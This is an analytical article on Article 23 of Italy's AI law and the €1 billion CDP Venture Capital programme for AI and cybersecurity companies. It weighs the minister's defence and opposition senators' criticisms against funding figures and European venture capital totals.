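According to the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, the investment must be in equity (shares) or quasi-equity (instruments that behave much like shares, such as loans that convert into them). A company that sells shares does not have to repay the money, as it would with a bank loan, but its founders give up part of the ownership.

Small and medium-sized companies qualify if they are innovative, have high growth potential and work in AI, cybersecurity or the technologies behind them, which include quantum technologies, 5G and other telecommunications. They can be at any stage from first experiments to expansion. Highly innovative larger companies in the same fields also qualify, with the aim of developing them into "national technology champions". All of them need an operating base in Italy, but the article does not require Italian owners or reserve any share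 of the money for small companies or for champions.

The enterprise ministry is the investor, and CDP Venture Capital picks the companies. According to the firm's annual report, *Relazione Finanziaria Annuale 2025*, the chief executive and the fund's managers propose an investment, and a committee gives an opinion that the board must obtain but need not follow. Four of the board's nine members are independent. The firm has close ties to the state, since CDP owns 70% of it and the national development agency, Invitalia, owns the rest. But its managers are supposed to invest on market terms and earn a return, so a minister cannot simply tell them to build a national champion.

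Article 23 also gives seats on the funds' governing bodies to Butti's department and ACN. ACN's seat is awkward because the agency supervises AI systems on the market and could have to inspect a company partly owned by a fund it helps govern. ACN's knowledge of security threats is a good reason to consult it about cybersecurity companies, but it could give that advice without a seat.

### Existing money

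The €1 billion comes from existing money. Article 23 draws on a venture capital support fund that dates from December 2018, and the law's ban on new public costs applies here too. CDP Venture Capital had also announced the sum before the cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024. Reuters' *Italian state lender to invest 1 billion euros in 5 years in AI* (2024) reported on 8 April that the firm would invest €1 billion in AI and cybersecurity over five years.

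The €1 billion was still much more than the government had first considered. A government source had earlier told Reuters that Italy planned to set aside around €150 million to launch an AI fund, and that CDP would add its own money. Butti said at the time that the government wanted to make Italian industry more independent.

Half of the billion goes through CDP Venture Capital's Artificial Intelligence Fund, which began operating on 15 October 2024, almost a year before the law took effect. The ministry provides €450 million of the fund's €500 million, under a 2021 authorisation to invest up to €2 billion in venture capital. CDP Equity, another company in the CDP group, has signed up for the remaining €50 million, subject to a change in the fund's rules. By the end of 2025 the government had assigned almost all of the €2 billion, including €550 million to schemes outside CDP Venture Capital's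 funds.

The law lets CDP Venture Capital's other funds supply the other half of the €1 billion by co-investing. Many of those funds also invest in fields such as biotechnology and clean energy, so AI companies will probably have to compete with companies in those fields for that money.

(*Italia*, the firm's AI strategy paper, wrongly credits the billion to the EU's AI Act, which gives CDP Venture Capital no money.)

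The law seems to add permission for the support fund to back companies too large to count as small or medium-sized, since it orders the government to update the fund's 2019 rules to cover them. That matters for the national champion, but much less for start-ups, which the AI Fund could already back.

### Butti's defence

Butti told Alfieri that the government had provided €1 billion of "public investment" to finance start-ups and innovative projects and bring research and business closer together. Three weeks later he told Astorri that the money was mainly for young Italian start-ups, so that they could complete their projects. He said it would also contribute to an industrial policy that leads to a national champion.

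"Public investment" is accurate for the AI Fund, since the ministry and a state-controlled company supply all of its money. But the phrase can suggest a billion euros of new spending, and the law sets that amount only as a maximum. "Financing" is also broader than what the law provides, because start-ups cannot get grants or ordinary loans under Article 23.

His point about research is the strongest. The article mentions technology transfer hubs, which help scientists turn their work into companies, and CDP Venture Capital lists the poor conversion of Italian research into patents and start-ups among the market's main weaknesses. The firm has six such hubs, developed with 20 universities and research centres. Generative Bionics, which makes humanoid robots, received its seed investment in 2024 from RoboIT, part of CDP Venture Capital, according to BeBeez, a news site on private capital. That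 was before the law, so the example supports the method more than Article 23.

### Many start-ups and one champion

Butti wanted the fund both to help many start-ups and to produce a champion. In 2025, CDP Venture Capital approved €167 million for 57 start-ups that develop AI or use it in their products and processes, or about €2.9 million each. Reuters reported that €580 million would go to start-ups under the April 2024 plan, which would be enough for about 200 investments of that average size.

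The other €420 million would cover eight investments of €50 million each. CDP Venture Capital calls any funding round of at least that size a "mega deal". It usually invests alongside others, so it could take part in more than eight such rounds. But successful start-ups come back for more money, which would reduce the number of companies it could fund.

Both aims are therefore affordable if a champion means a strong company in a particular field. CDP Venture Capital's *Italia* suggests this meaning, with priorities such as small language models for Italian businesses, specialised chips and industrial robots. But the sum is far too small for a company that would compete with the largest American and Chinese developers in every field, since €420 million over five years is €84 million a year.

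The law refers to champions in the plural, while Butti spoke of one. The plural is wiser, because nobody can reliably predict which company will succeed. CDP Venture Capital's *Artificial Intelligence fund* page likewise describes investing in start-ups that aim to become global champions. On this approach, supporting start-ups and building champions overlap, since a start-up may grow into a champion.

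Funding is harder to find once a company outgrows its first investors. CDP Venture Capital admits that few Italian fund managers can finance rounds from the intermediate stage onwards. A promising company may therefore need foreign money, and its new owners may care little whether it remains a national champion.

### The critics' comparisons

The opposition attacked the amount when the Senate gave the law its final approval in September 2025. Antonio Nicita of the Democratic Party told Alfieri that putting only €1 billion into something so fundamental showed how little the government believed in it and how little the majority wanted to exercise the digital sovereignty it boasted about.

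The size of the fund alone cannot prove whether the government considers AI a priority. Nicita could have made a stronger argument from the source of the money, because one might expect a government that considered AI a priority to add to what CDP Venture Capital had already announced.

Marco Lombardo of the centrist party Azione asked the government whether it expected thanks for a billion when China was investing 200 billion. The Senate record of his speech does not specify the currency or period of the 200 billion figure, or whether it includes private money. The figure is unlikely to represent one year of comparable investment, since global AI investment was just over $250 billion in 2024, according to CDP Venture Capital, which cites Stanford University's AI Index.

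Lombardo may still be right that China is investing more than Italy. China's economy is roughly eight times the size of Italy's, so if his figure is in euros and covers five years, like the Italian plan, China would be investing about 25 times as much relative to the size of its economy. But the comparison would be unfair to Italy if the Chinese total included spending by private companies, because the Italian €1 billion excludes private investment.

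Luigi Nave of the Five Star Movement called the comparison with the policies and investments of France and Germany "disastrous", but Alfieri quotes no figures from him. Another senator, Luigi Spagnolli, mentioned French spending of tens of millions of euros on AI in public administration, which Article 23 does not finance.

Comparing the fund with venture capital investment is fairer, because that is the kind of investment the law authorises. If CDP Venture Capital spreads the €1 billion evenly over five years, it will invest €200 million a year. The table compares that amount with the venture capital invested in each country in 2025, using totals from CDP Venture Capital.

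| Country | Venture capital invested in 2025 | €200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about €22 billion | 0.9% |
| Germany | about €8.3 billion | 2.4% |
| France | about €7.9 billion | 2.5% |
| Italy | €2.2 billion | 8.9% |

€200 million a year is substantial in Italy, though it would be minor in France or Germany. It would do little to close Italy's gap with France of about €5.7 billion a year. Much of the €200 million is probably already in the Italian total, since CDP Venture Capital approved €167 million for AI-related start-ups in 2025. The Italian total is also somewhat inflated, because €594 million of it went to companies based abroad with mostly Italian founders.

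These figures support Nave's general impression that Italian companies have less capital available. But they cover every sector and combine public with private money, so they do not show that the French and German governments spend more on AI. Butti can also take some encouragement from France, whose market, according to CDP Venture Capital, was about as small in the mid-2010s as Italy's is now and reached roughly €5 billion within five years.

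Equity also differs from other public spending because the state may get its money back. CDP Venture Capital reports that its direct funds received 1.6 times what they had invested in the companies they sold in 2025. That figure excludes sales that returned less than a tenth of the investment, so it overstates the overall return. CDP Venture Capital's funds last 10 to 15 years, so nobody will know for a long time whether the AI investments paid off.

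### The ministry as investor

Enrico Borghi of Italia Viva, another centrist opposition party, objected more to who would invest the money than to the amount. He complained in the Senate that the law once again relied on the enterprise ministry to invest, and asked whether the government wanted AI to end up like Industria 5.0, a tax credit scheme for companies that modernise. He said the state should enable companies to compete globally instead of resorting to central direction.

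Borghi's objection is partly misdirected, because the ministry pays but professional fund managers choose the companies. The ministry can send a representative to the AI Fund's advisory board, which gives opinions on matters such as conflicts of interest and breaches of investment limits. The objection makes more sense as a concern about dependence on the ministry, which supplies nine-tenths of the AI Fund. A later government with different priorities could leave a successor fund short of money. CDP Venture Capital wants more pension funds, banks and insurers to invest in the market, and asks for continuity in public funding.

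### The record to the end of 2025

By 31 December 2025 the AI Fund had invested in seven start-ups, five directly and two through a technology transfer hub. Information technology made up 55% of the portfolio, industrial technology 30% and financial technology 15%. The fund had called in €38 million of its €500 million from investors. This included management fees and other costs, so the start-ups received less.

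The total approved across all of CDP Venture Capital's funds is much higher, at €243 million for 118 start-ups. But that total includes companies that merely use AI, some of which Article 23 may not cover, and the money has not necessarily been paid. The AI Fund accounts for only half of the programme, so neither figure measures exactly how much of the billion the firm has used.

Calling in 8% of the money in just over fourteen months is slow but not alarming, because venture capital funds collect money as they find companies to invest in. The firm's Large Ventures Fund, which backs more mature start-ups, had called in about a third of its main fund after three years. The AI Fund was not short of money at the end of 2025, so the critics' complaint about the total had yet to be tested. Because these figures stop less than three months after the law took effect, they reflect the 2024 programme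 more than the law.

### The guarantee fund

Butti told Astorri in October 2025 that the government was also considering a guarantee fund solely for AI, similar to the one for small and medium-sized businesses. The idea was for a committee of ministries to work out how to set it up. He gave no amount or date. Law 132/2025 does not create such a fund, and Article 23 could not pay for one because it allows only equity and quasi-equity investments.

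Under a loan guarantee, the state covers part of a bank's loss if a borrower fails to repay. Guarantees suit an established company that wants to buy AI tools and has the income to repay a loan, but lacks enough collateral. Such a company has little use for a venture capital fund, which looks for businesses that could grow very fast.

Susanna Camusso of the Democratic Party argued in the Senate in September that spending on AI would achieve very little if workers did not learn to use it. Citing a report by CNEL, a public advisory body on the economy and labour, she said that only 4.7% of Italian companies with more than ten employees invest in AI. About a quarter of companies invest in training for technological and digital innovation.

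Her objection would still apply if the fund were several times larger. Italian start-ups need customers as well as investors, and Article 23 does not directly help ordinary companies buy what the start-ups make. A guarantee fund could make those purchases easier to finance, though the companies would still have to train their staff.
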